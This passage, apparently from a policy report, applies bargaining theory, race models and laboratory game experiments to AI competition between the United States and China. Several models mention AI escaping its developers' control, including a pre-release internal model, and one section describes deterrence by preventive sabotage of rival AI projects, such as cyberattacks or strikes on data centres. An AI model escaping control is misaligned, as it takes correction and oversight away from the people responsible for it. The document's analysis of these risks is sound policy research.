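Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes over broadcasting, the radio spectrum and satellites were mostly of this type. Governments disagreed about where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. Krasner argued that power decides such disputes. A strong state can influence who takes part in the negotiations, who moves first, and how much the others lose by refusing. In the AI example, if A's companies sold most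 of the models used in other countries, foreign customers would ask for results from test X, and B would lose more by insisting on Y.

### What institutions add

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gave the main account of why self-interested states set up lasting rules and organizations. Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's own policies happen to suit the others, so they need no institution. Cooperation requires states to adjust their policies to one another, and institutions can make this easier.

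An international institution can collect information about what its members do, so that cheating is easier to notice and a state that keeps its word gains a reputation for it. Written rules help states agree on what counts as cheating, and settled procedures reduce the time and money spent negotiating each deal. When the institution deals with several issues together, a state that loses on one can receive something on another. Regular meetings also make states expect to deal with each other for longer, so they have more to lose by cheating.

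Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast (1993) explained how an institution can create a focal point where none stands out. European Community members had promised to trade freely, but it was unclear which national product rules broke that promise. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany for keeping out a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained too little alcohol under German rules. The case became known for the principle that a product lawfully sold in one member country could generally be sold in the others. Other principles might have worked as well, but once the court had chosen this one, every government had the same idea of what a breach was and could respond to it. The United States and China have no such court over them, so any body that interpreted an AI agreement would depend on both governments continuing to accept its rulings.

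Mearsheimer thought institutions had "minimal influence on state behavior". He argued that the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their power, and that the rules change when power does. He saw NATO as an American tool for dealing with the Soviet threat, and thought the balance between the superpowers kept Europe stable. He also complained that Keohane and like-minded scholars had mostly explained cooperation over trade and the environment. Cheating is more dangerous in military deals, where the victim may lose a war rather than money. He did accept that rivals could make deals such as the superpowers' arms control agreements when the terms roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied each side's worries about cheating.

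Keohane and Martin, in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), asked why major governments would spend so much money and prestige on institutions that made no difference. They pointed out that in 1990 Mearsheimer expected the European Community to weaken and NATO perhaps to break up without the Soviet threat, yet five years later both were taking in new members. They also argued that their theory applied to security as well as economics. Realists say that states must assume the worst about rivals because they are uncertain about them, so reliable information should be especially valuable in security matters. An institution could also show who was gaining more from a deal, for instance by publishing military spending. Keohane and Martin claimed that, given the same power and interests, it matters whether an institution exists, but not that institutions could prevent war whatever the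 distribution of power.

NATO's survival is weak evidence about rivals because its members were allies. The argument about information applies better to the United States and China, provided the institution learns something that their intelligence services do not already know and that neither side can fake. A testing body that saw only the models firms chose to submit would reveal little about the ones they kept back.

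### The bargain and its enforcement

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that it is usually a mistake to ask whether states face a coordination problem or an enforcement problem. States can almost always write an agreement in several ways, so they first have to bargain over which version to adopt and then enforce it.

In his model, two states choose between two versions of a deal, each of which favours one of them. They hold out, paying the cost of having no deal, until one gives in. After that they are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either can cheat for a while before the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good. A state will keep the deal if

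r × L ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future, and L is how long a breach goes unnoticed or unanswered. Each year, the state gains z from the deal, gains a from cheating while the other side complies, or loses c without a deal. The formula compares receiving z forever with receiving a for a time L and then losing c forever. A deal is therefore easier to enforce if states care about the future, notice cheating quickly, gain little from it, and would suffer without a deal. For two equally powerful states, an even split is the easiest to enforce, because in an uneven split the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat.

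Caring about the future has the opposite effect on bargaining, because a state that expects to live with a deal for decades gains more by holding out for the version it prefers and loses less by waiting. If the states do not agree at once, the average delay is D / [r × (1 + 2c − D)] years, where D is the difference in value between the two versions, r is the annual discount rate, and c is the cost of having no deal, assumed to be the same for both states.

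Suppose that a deal produces a total gain of 1 a year, split 60–40 in favour of one state or the other. Having no deal costs each state 0.5 a year, and cheating is worth 5 a year until the other side responds. The formulas give these results:

| Yearly discount rate | Longest a breach can go unanswered | Average time to reach a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 8.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 10 per cent | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
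| 40 per cent | 5 months | 3 months |

The bottom row describes a government that thinks AI will settle the balance of power within a few years. It would agree quickly, but the deal would need fast detection of cheating. A government that expects a long rivalry could accept slower inspections, but it might argue over the terms for years. The gain from cheating also matters. If it were 50 a year instead of 5, the 1.8 years in the middle row would shrink to about nine weeks.

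The result about delay is less certain than the result about enforcement. Fearon's model allowed only two versions of the deal, and he acknowledged that delay might disappear if states could offer compromises. Models that allow compromise offers differ on whether agreement comes at once or takes a long time. Even in Fearon's model, one state may give way at the start, and he noted that a focal point could speed up agreement.

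Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. The superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them cooperate, but they entered an arms race. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that America should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this provided. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms. The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors also made agreement harder, so the case does not isolate the effect of bargaining.

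Trade talks are a clearer example because the parties worried less about cheating. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their main concessions just before the American negotiators' authority expired. A limited term might also make an AI agreement easier to reach. If a testing agreement covered only the next generation of models, less would depend on its terms, so each side would have less reason to hold out for better ones. But each side would also lose less by breaking it.

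Fearon also concluded that governments have no reason to bargain hard over a deal if they expect that nobody could enforce it. They may instead discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Long arguments over the details of an AI test would therefore be a better sign than quick agreement on a general statement, because they would suggest that both sides expected the result to bind them.

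### What a common test would need

These theories suggest four conditions under which a common test standard could coordinate the United States and China. The standard has to stand out from the alternatives, it should burden both countries about equally, each side must be able to see breaches, and breaking the standard must bring little gain.

A rule that developers test every model before release stands out as "no gas" did, but a rule that a model may complete at most 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks does not, since 35 or 45 per cent would serve as well. Such a threshold needs a round number, a precedent or an outside proposal to make it stand out. The proposal need not come from both sides. Schelling imagined a parachutist who remarks before an accident that he would head for the highest hill if he ever had to meet someone below. The other parachutist will go there too, even if he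 thinks it a stupid choice, because it is the only suggestion he has heard. A testing institute in a third country could coordinate rivals in the same way by publishing a usable method first.

Equal burdens matter less for coordination than for bargaining and enforcement. The players who accepted $2 so that their partners could have $3 still coordinated well. But governments can argue over the terms for years, and one that resents its share has more reason to cheat later. A test that needed huge amounts of computing power, for example, would favour the United States if its laboratories had more chips to spare. An unequal deal can also be more stable, because a state that could easily manage without a deal might keep only one that favoured it.

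Breaches are easiest to detect when the standard applies to models sold to the public. A rival can buy access and run the test itself, so a developer that reported a false score would risk exposure. Outsiders cannot test a model that a firm uses only internally. The parties could base the agreement on release, which they can observe, but it would then not cover an internal model that a developer was using to help build its next one.

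A laboratory has little to gain from breaking a standard that covers only how it reports results, since it might lose customers who want to compare models. The temptation to cheat is much greater if the standard can also delay a profitable release.

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. In Fearon's formula, even a large gain from cheating does little to undermine cooperation if the other side responds almost immediately. He noted that this fails if a single breach shifts power permanently, because the victim can no longer punish the cheat. Where the temptation to cheat is large, Schelling proposed dividing an agreement into small steps. Two people who would not trust each other to give a million dollars to the Red Cross might each give a little at a time, so that neither risked more than one small payment. Washington and Beijing could likewise exchange testing methods,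 then results for released models, and later results for unreleased ones. A decision to hold back a model that could give one of them a lasting lead would be harder to divide.

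## Mathematical models of an AI race

In a trust dilemma, four payoffs determine how confident a state must be that its rival will show restraint before it is better off doing the same. Let a be the state's payoff if both show restraint, b its payoff if it races alone, c its payoff if both race, and d its payoff if it alone shows restraint. Let p be the probability the state assigns to its rival showing restraint.

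A state that holds back expects p × a + (1 − p) × d, and a state that races expects p × b + (1 − p) × c. If a is larger than b and c is larger than d, restraint pays when

p ≥ (c − d) / [(a − b) + (c − d)]

Here c − d is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and a − b is what it gains by holding back when its rival also holds back. If a = 10, b = 8, c = 3 and d = 0, the threshold is 3 / (2 + 3), or 0.6, so the state needs to be at least 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back.

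Raising d from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold to one third. This represents a world where a cheated state can recover, because defence is easier than attack or because the state sees the breach early. Cutting b from 8 to 4 also lowers the threshold to one third. This represents a world where a lone racer gains less, because its lead would not last or because it might lose control of what it builds. If b rises above a, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a state does better by racing however confident it is that the other will cooperate.

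### Four papers and their payoffs

The simplest of the recent models is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to reach AGI wins a prize F, and the other gets a smaller prize S. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by K, which covers dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

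A country that accelerates alone adds (0.5 − x)(F − S) to its expected prize, where F and S are the prizes for first and second place and x is the slower country's chance of winning. If this gain is more than the shared cost K, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, and the confidence each needs that the other will hold back is (0.5 − x)(F − S) / K. For example, with prizes of 100 and 40 and a 30 per cent chance of winning for the slower country, accelerating alone adds 12. If the shared cost is 10, no amount of trust is enough to make holding back worthwhile. If it is 20, each country must be 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back, and if it is 40, only 30 per cent.

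These results depend on the assumption that one racer creates as much danger as two. If a single racer caused only half the cost, the trust dilemma would disappear. At a full cost of 20, each side would do better to accelerate whatever its rival did, and at a full cost of 40, each would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change.

In a repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and if either breaks a deal to keep to the baseline, both accelerate from then on. With the shared cost of 10, and assuming that faster work earns nothing extra before AGI arrives, a country expects 70 from keeping the deal and 66 from breaking it if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 90 per cent, it still expects 70 from keeping the deal but 70.8 from breaking it, so the deal fails.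 The calculation also assumes that each country can see what the other did in the last round, and that a round of racing leaves no lasting lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from racing advocates' belief that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, the paper argues, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the few people running it could overturn democracy at home. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma.

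Their table gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. As printed, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a lone racer. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text. If those two numbers are swapped, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will also hold back.

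An example elsewhere in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the US does not. The US regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. On these assumptions, the US should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent confident that China will not build. The example leaves out war and the seizure of power at home. If those raised the chance that racing ends in disaster to 50 per cent, the US would need to be only 50 per cent confident.

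Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had earlier adjusted the payoffs one at a time in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They start from the view they oppose, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 2 and 0 for a, b, c and d. They cut c to 1 because racing leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt. They cut b to 3 because a small lead may not give a state dominance, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. With these two changes, a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will too. They then raise a to 5 because cooperation reduces the dangers, which lowers the required probability to one third. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one third is not an estimate.

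Raising a matters most, but it is also the most debatable change because it includes the benefits of joint work on safety and verification in what two states get by not racing. Two states that stopped racing without working together might still get 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state's choice affects its rival's. In the formula above, p is the same whether or not the state races. Suppose instead that the rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back if the state does, but only a 20 per cent chance if the state races. With the same payoffs of 10, 8, 3 and 0, restraint is then worth 5 and racing 4, so restraint is the better choice even though 50 per cent is below the 60 per cent threshold. The state's choice can have this effect only if the rival can see what the state is doing.

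In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. In their model, a state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets less, or nothing if the winner takes all. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states lose C. A pausing state never loses control.

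Suppose two equal states compete in a winner-takes-all race and are fairly sure what it takes to win. Let C be the harm of losing control divided by the benefit of a safe win. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause holds if C is at least 1.6. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Between these values, the states are in a trust dilemma.

The result changes when one state is ahead. A state that would win 88 per cent of the time at equal speeds pauses once C reaches 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the rival pauses only when C is above 3.6. Between those values, the rival races to overtake the paused leader.

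Roussel and colleagues took the 15 per cent figure from surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, the equal states would need a C of 2.9 for a mutual pause to hold. Under the pause in their model, one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The thresholds therefore do not apply to a permanent ban, which would give neither state the prize.

The table applies the formula to all four papers. For Abraham and colleagues it uses the prizes of 100 and 40 from the example above, and for Roussel and colleagues it uses the two equal states.

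| Paper and case | a | b | c | d | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, shared cost of 10 | 70 | 72 | 60 | 48 | No amount is enough |
| Abraham and colleagues, shared cost of 20 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 | 60% |
| Katzke and Futerman, two numbers exchanged | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
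| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Roussel and colleagues, C = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| Roussel and colleagues, C = 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | 31% |

In every row, a state does best to race if its rival races. The papers disagree about whether a state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, which depends on how large the winner's prize is and how likely the winner is to survive winning. These payoffs are modeling assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

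### Cutting corners on safety

The payoff tables treat racing as a single choice, but a developer can also race a little by taking slightly less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this, and much of the later work builds on it. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Its progress is its ability minus its care. The team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with a probability equal to that team's care.

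Suppose each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and both know one of them is ahead by 0.3. If the leader takes full care, the laggard can win by setting its own care just below 0.7. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its care to 0.3. The laggard could then win only by taking no care, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the gap were 0.1, the chance would be 90 per cent.

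If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, taking a little less care improves a team's chance of winning only a little. When abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each team sets its care at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The average gap between the teams' abilities is one third, so when both abilities are known, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Knowing the abilities raises the risk on average, but lowers it when one team is more than 0.5 ahead.

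This result depends on a contest in which the team that does slightly more wins everything. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that nobody knows exactly what it takes to build transformative AI, which it defines as a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. It adds that the 2016 model has only one round, so the model omits the use of information to detect and punish cheating.

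*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, studies rivals who are unsure of each other's abilities. Abraham and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing what each side knows can encourage cooperation. Roussel and colleagues cite it, along with the 2016 paper, for the finding that a smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier.

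States also choose when to deploy a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race to deploy a risky technology in which states learn more by waiting. Suppose that a safe launch is worth 1, a disaster 0, and letting the rival launch first 0.3. Launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and another month of work would cut it to 17 per cent. If the rival has a 2 per cent chance of launching in that month, waiting is worth about 0.82 and launching now 0.80, so the state waits. At 10 per cent, waiting is worth about 0.78, so the state launches.

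### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

In a draft paper, Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by giving it technology. They took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

In the model, two states do research. Each discovery brings benefits, but research can also cause accidents that harm both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which brings a lasting gain to the state that makes it and a lasting loss to the other. The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and receives one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach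 transformative AI first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the deal holds can depend heavily on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, it holds only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three discoveries ahead fears the race too little to share. A higher penalty for losing can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty from 4 per period to 1, no gap produced a deal, because the leader had less to fear from a race.

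Offering the laggard money instead of technology to stop racing can fail because the gap between it and the leader keeps growing. The laggard refuses the deal because it expects the payments to stop once it is too far behind to threaten anyone. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. This is more likely if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents are common or severe, because secret research then gains the laggard little. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. These calculations show that such deals are possible, but not that they are likely. The model also requires the laggard to give up transformative AI altogether, which a great power would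 probably find hard to accept.

### Pacing development to match safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow AI development without government intervention. The model is based on the fact that AI safety can improve while developers hold back. Fudenberg and Koh built it in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and the heads of several rival firms backed him.

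Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster happens, and it may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard until safety has caught up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

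A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, and that both firms start exactly on it. If both pace themselves to match safety, their capabilities grow at speed g and their profits at rate g(α − β). With a starting profit of 1, each firm's future profits are worth

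1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but disaster may end them at any time. They are worth

1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is better for both when the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate cancels out. If safety advances half as fast as racing firms (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.1, the threshold is 5 per cent per unit of time, such as a year.

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. Permanent pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same 5 per cent. Below that rate, either firm can guarantee itself more by racing.

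Racing is harder to get rid of. A firm that slows down together with its rival gives up growth at rate α − β, because it also escapes the harm that the rival's progress would have done. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate α. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, that is 15 per cent:

| Hazard above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
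|---|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Yes | No |
| 5 to 15 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15 per cent | No | Yes |

The middle row resembles a trust dilemma. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

When one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to give up its lead. The laggard races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or pauses, sometimes after racing a little further. The firms may start so far above the threshold that they never pause. With a hazard of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 20 per cent, two tied firms would pause together only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years, and would otherwise keep racing.

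Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the 5 and 15 per cent figures would fall to 2 and 6 per cent. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does greater patience if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as racing firms do.

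### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability. In practice, firms use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which a new model is hidden from outsiders, earns no money and creates no danger. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. Its rival will race too once it finds out, but by then the firm has a lead that it can keep.

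If the hazard is below 5 per cent, pacing fails even with no lag. If it is 15 per cent or more, pacing can survive any lag. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With a discount rate of 20 per cent, the longest workable lag is about eight months when the hazard is 6 per cent and about four years when it is 10 per cent. These figures rest on invented profit rates, but they illustrate how much more openness two firms need when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

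Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models. Their assumption that internal models are harmless is weak, since a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it.

### From firms to states

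Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, and say in a footnote only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States may care more than firms about their relative position, which in the model means that β is closer to α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.29, mutual pacing is better for both once the hazard exceeds 0.5 per cent, because neither loses much when both slow down. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 15 per cent, because a state that slows down alone loses as much as before. Strong rivalry would therefore make a reliable agreement more attractive, but would not make it safer for one state to slow down first.

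States might also weigh a disaster differently than firms do. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society, which governments have more reason to do.

The biggest difference may be that their model has no finish line. A firm that races in secret gains a lead and higher profits, but it can never stop its rival from competing. The model's results therefore do not cover a breach that permanently shifts power. The other models include a prize for finishing first, but most have only one round.

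Some results hold under both kinds of assumption. A greater shared danger from racing makes restraint easier in the models of Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh. In Stafford and Trager's model, more harmful accidents can also persuade a leader to share its discoveries. In each of the models with repeated choices, racing remains a stable outcome over a wide range of conditions, so the two sides may keep racing even when the danger is large enough that restraint would be better for both.

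The effect of a close race is much less certain. In the 2016 model, the risk of disaster is highest when the teams are level. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states are more likely to race than a leader and a laggard are, but they can also agree to a mutual pause at a lower level of danger. In Stafford and Trager's model, deals sometimes work only when the gap is medium. These models cannot justify a policy of preserving a large American lead, or of letting China catch up, without evidence about which assumptions fit.

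All the recent models described here have two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, and the 2016 paper found that extra teams can increase the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace of AI development in their countries, so their results apply to the United States only if the federal government can slow down several competing companies at once.

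## Laboratory games, wargames and simulations

Several of the models in the previous section have two stable outcomes, one where both sides race and one where both hold back. The mathematics does not determine which one people will reach. Economists have tried to find out by paying volunteers to play simple versions of these games, and defence analysts have asked experts and former officials to act out an AI crisis.

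The volunteers were mostly students, who played for small sums and did not answer to an army or a cabinet, and none of the laboratory games described here was about AI. But experimenters can change one feature of a game and hold the rest fixed, which nobody can do with great powers. This lets them test whether a focal point or the prospect of future dealings affects behaviour at all.

### Focal points when one side gains more

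Experimenters have widely replicated Schelling's results for games where every successful match pays both players the same (*Focal points in experimental bargaining games*). A small difference in pay can change the result. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) paired players who could not talk, asked each to choose X or Y, and paid them only if their choices matched.

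| Pay if both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Pay if both choose Y (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Expected rate of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Players who chose by coin toss would match half the time. When payoffs differed by ten cents, the rate fell well below that because most players chose the letter that paid their partner more. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the letter that paid themselves more, and again they often failed to match. Schelling's informal sample had matched more often in the unequal coin puzzle.

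Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes in games with unequal payoffs left the rate of matches about the same. Hiding the other player's payoff also does little to help. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only what they themselves would earn. The players could not use this information to coordinate, but it still influenced their choices, and cues in the game helped them only a little.

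Focal points work better when players divide things up. In an earlier experiment, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a table of valuable discs. Each player claimed some of the discs without talking to the other, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. Some discs lay closer to one player's side. Distance did not affect their value, but players used it to decide who should claim which discs, and they wasted less money than players without such a cue.

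Governments can talk to each other, so these results apply most directly to unspoken limits and to moves states make before negotiating. They suggest that fame alone will not lead states to settle on the same AI test if it slightly favours one country's laboratories. A rule that divides the work, such as "each government tests the models built on its own territory", may have a better chance. It links each party to part of the job, much as distance linked the players to the discs.

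### The least careful player

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment with a group version of the trust dilemma, in which students could all do well if nobody lost confidence in the others. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

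If everyone in a group chose 7, nobody could gain by choosing a lower number. In the first round, 33 of the 107 students chose 7 and two chose 1. But somebody in each group chose a fairly low number, which cut everyone's pay, and the others lowered their numbers in response. By the tenth round, 77 students chose 1, and the lowest number in each of the seven groups was 1.

The size of the group explains much of this. If the only choices were 1 and 7, a student would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that everyone else would choose 7 to choose it too. A single partner would have to choose 7 half the time, but 14 others acting independently would each have to choose it about 95 per cent of the time. When some of the same students later played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

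When the experimenters removed the penalty for being more cooperative than the others, most students chose 7, and when they restored it, the groups fell back to 1. Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes these results to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other players will do.

AI development has the same structure if an accident at one laboratory could harm everyone, because safety then depends on the least careful developer. Two governments that deal with each other repeatedly are more like the fixed pairs, while the firms that build the strongest models are more like the groups, although the firms are fewer and can see and talk to one another. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore work better if each government could answer for all its own firms.

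### Repeated play

The standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is repetition, and economists have tested it many times. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. In these experiments, two people played the same game repeatedly, and after each round a random draw, with odds the players knew, decided whether there would be another. Players then started again with a new partner, so they could learn from experience.

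The table shows the estimated share of players who would cooperate in the first round of a game, for one set of payoffs:

| Chance of another round | In their first game | In their seventh game | In their fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 per cent | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 89.5 per cent | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People who expected to meet again cooperated more. The difference was only 13 percentage points at first, but it grew to 61 as players found out what happened to those who cheated. The United States and China will go through the arrival of highly capable AI only once. They have long experience of each other in trade and diplomacy, but on AI they are closer to the players who were new to the game.

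Game theory predicts when cooperation can last between self-interested players, and laboratory results partly match its predictions. In their seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated at the start when the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible, compared with 14 per cent when the payoffs ruled it out. About half the players therefore cheated at the start even when cooperation could have lasted.

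The loss from being cheated explains part of the remaining variation in cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare two games in which each player earned 1 a round if both cooperated and 0 if both cheated, with an 87.5 per cent chance of another round. In the first game, a player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 1.33 and the partner lost 0.33, and about 86 per cent of players cooperated. In the second, the cheating player earned only slightly more, 1.5, but the partner lost 3.5, and only about a third of players cooperated.

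Their formula for the confidence a player needs adapts the threshold in the previous section to repeated games. It assumes that the partner either always cheats or cooperates until someone cheats. A player should cooperate if the chance that the partner is a cooperator is at least 5 per cent in the first game and 35 per cent in the second. Most people in the second game wanted more assurance than that. Across all the games, 56 per cent of players in their seventh game cooperated when the required confidence was below half, and 16 per cent did when it was above. Rivals will therefore probably restrain themselves less readily than the thresholds in the mathematical models imply.

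Unlike rivals in an AI race, each player in these experiments learned exactly what the other had done after every round, and the payoffs stayed the same throughout. In other experiments, where people knew which round would be the last, cooperation tended to collapse near the end. A government that thought the AI race was nearly over would have a similar reason to stop cooperating.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

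States can attack a rival's project, an option most laboratory players don't have. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this option. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other after being attacked. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes rivals responding to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. A state that expected this response would not make the bid.

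Hendrycks and his co-authors believed the great powers were already in this situation and wanted them to make it more stable. They suggested that governments agree on which forms of sabotage are more serious than others, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is seeking dominance.

The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can detect the project in time, can do it lasting damage, and is willing to do so. Suppose that holding back is worth 5 to a state, dominance is worth 10, and a sabotaged project is worth 2. The state will hold back only if it thinks successful sabotage is more than 62.5 per cent likely. If each condition has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, sabotage has a 73 per cent chance of success and the state holds back. If each has an 80 per cent chance, sabotage has a 51 per cent chance of success and the state goes ahead.

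Whether a country could detect a rival's superintelligence project in time depends mostly on the speed of AI progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China could respond to such a project in the United States. If the final stage took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and react. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could happen before China noticed, although the institute thinks this would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

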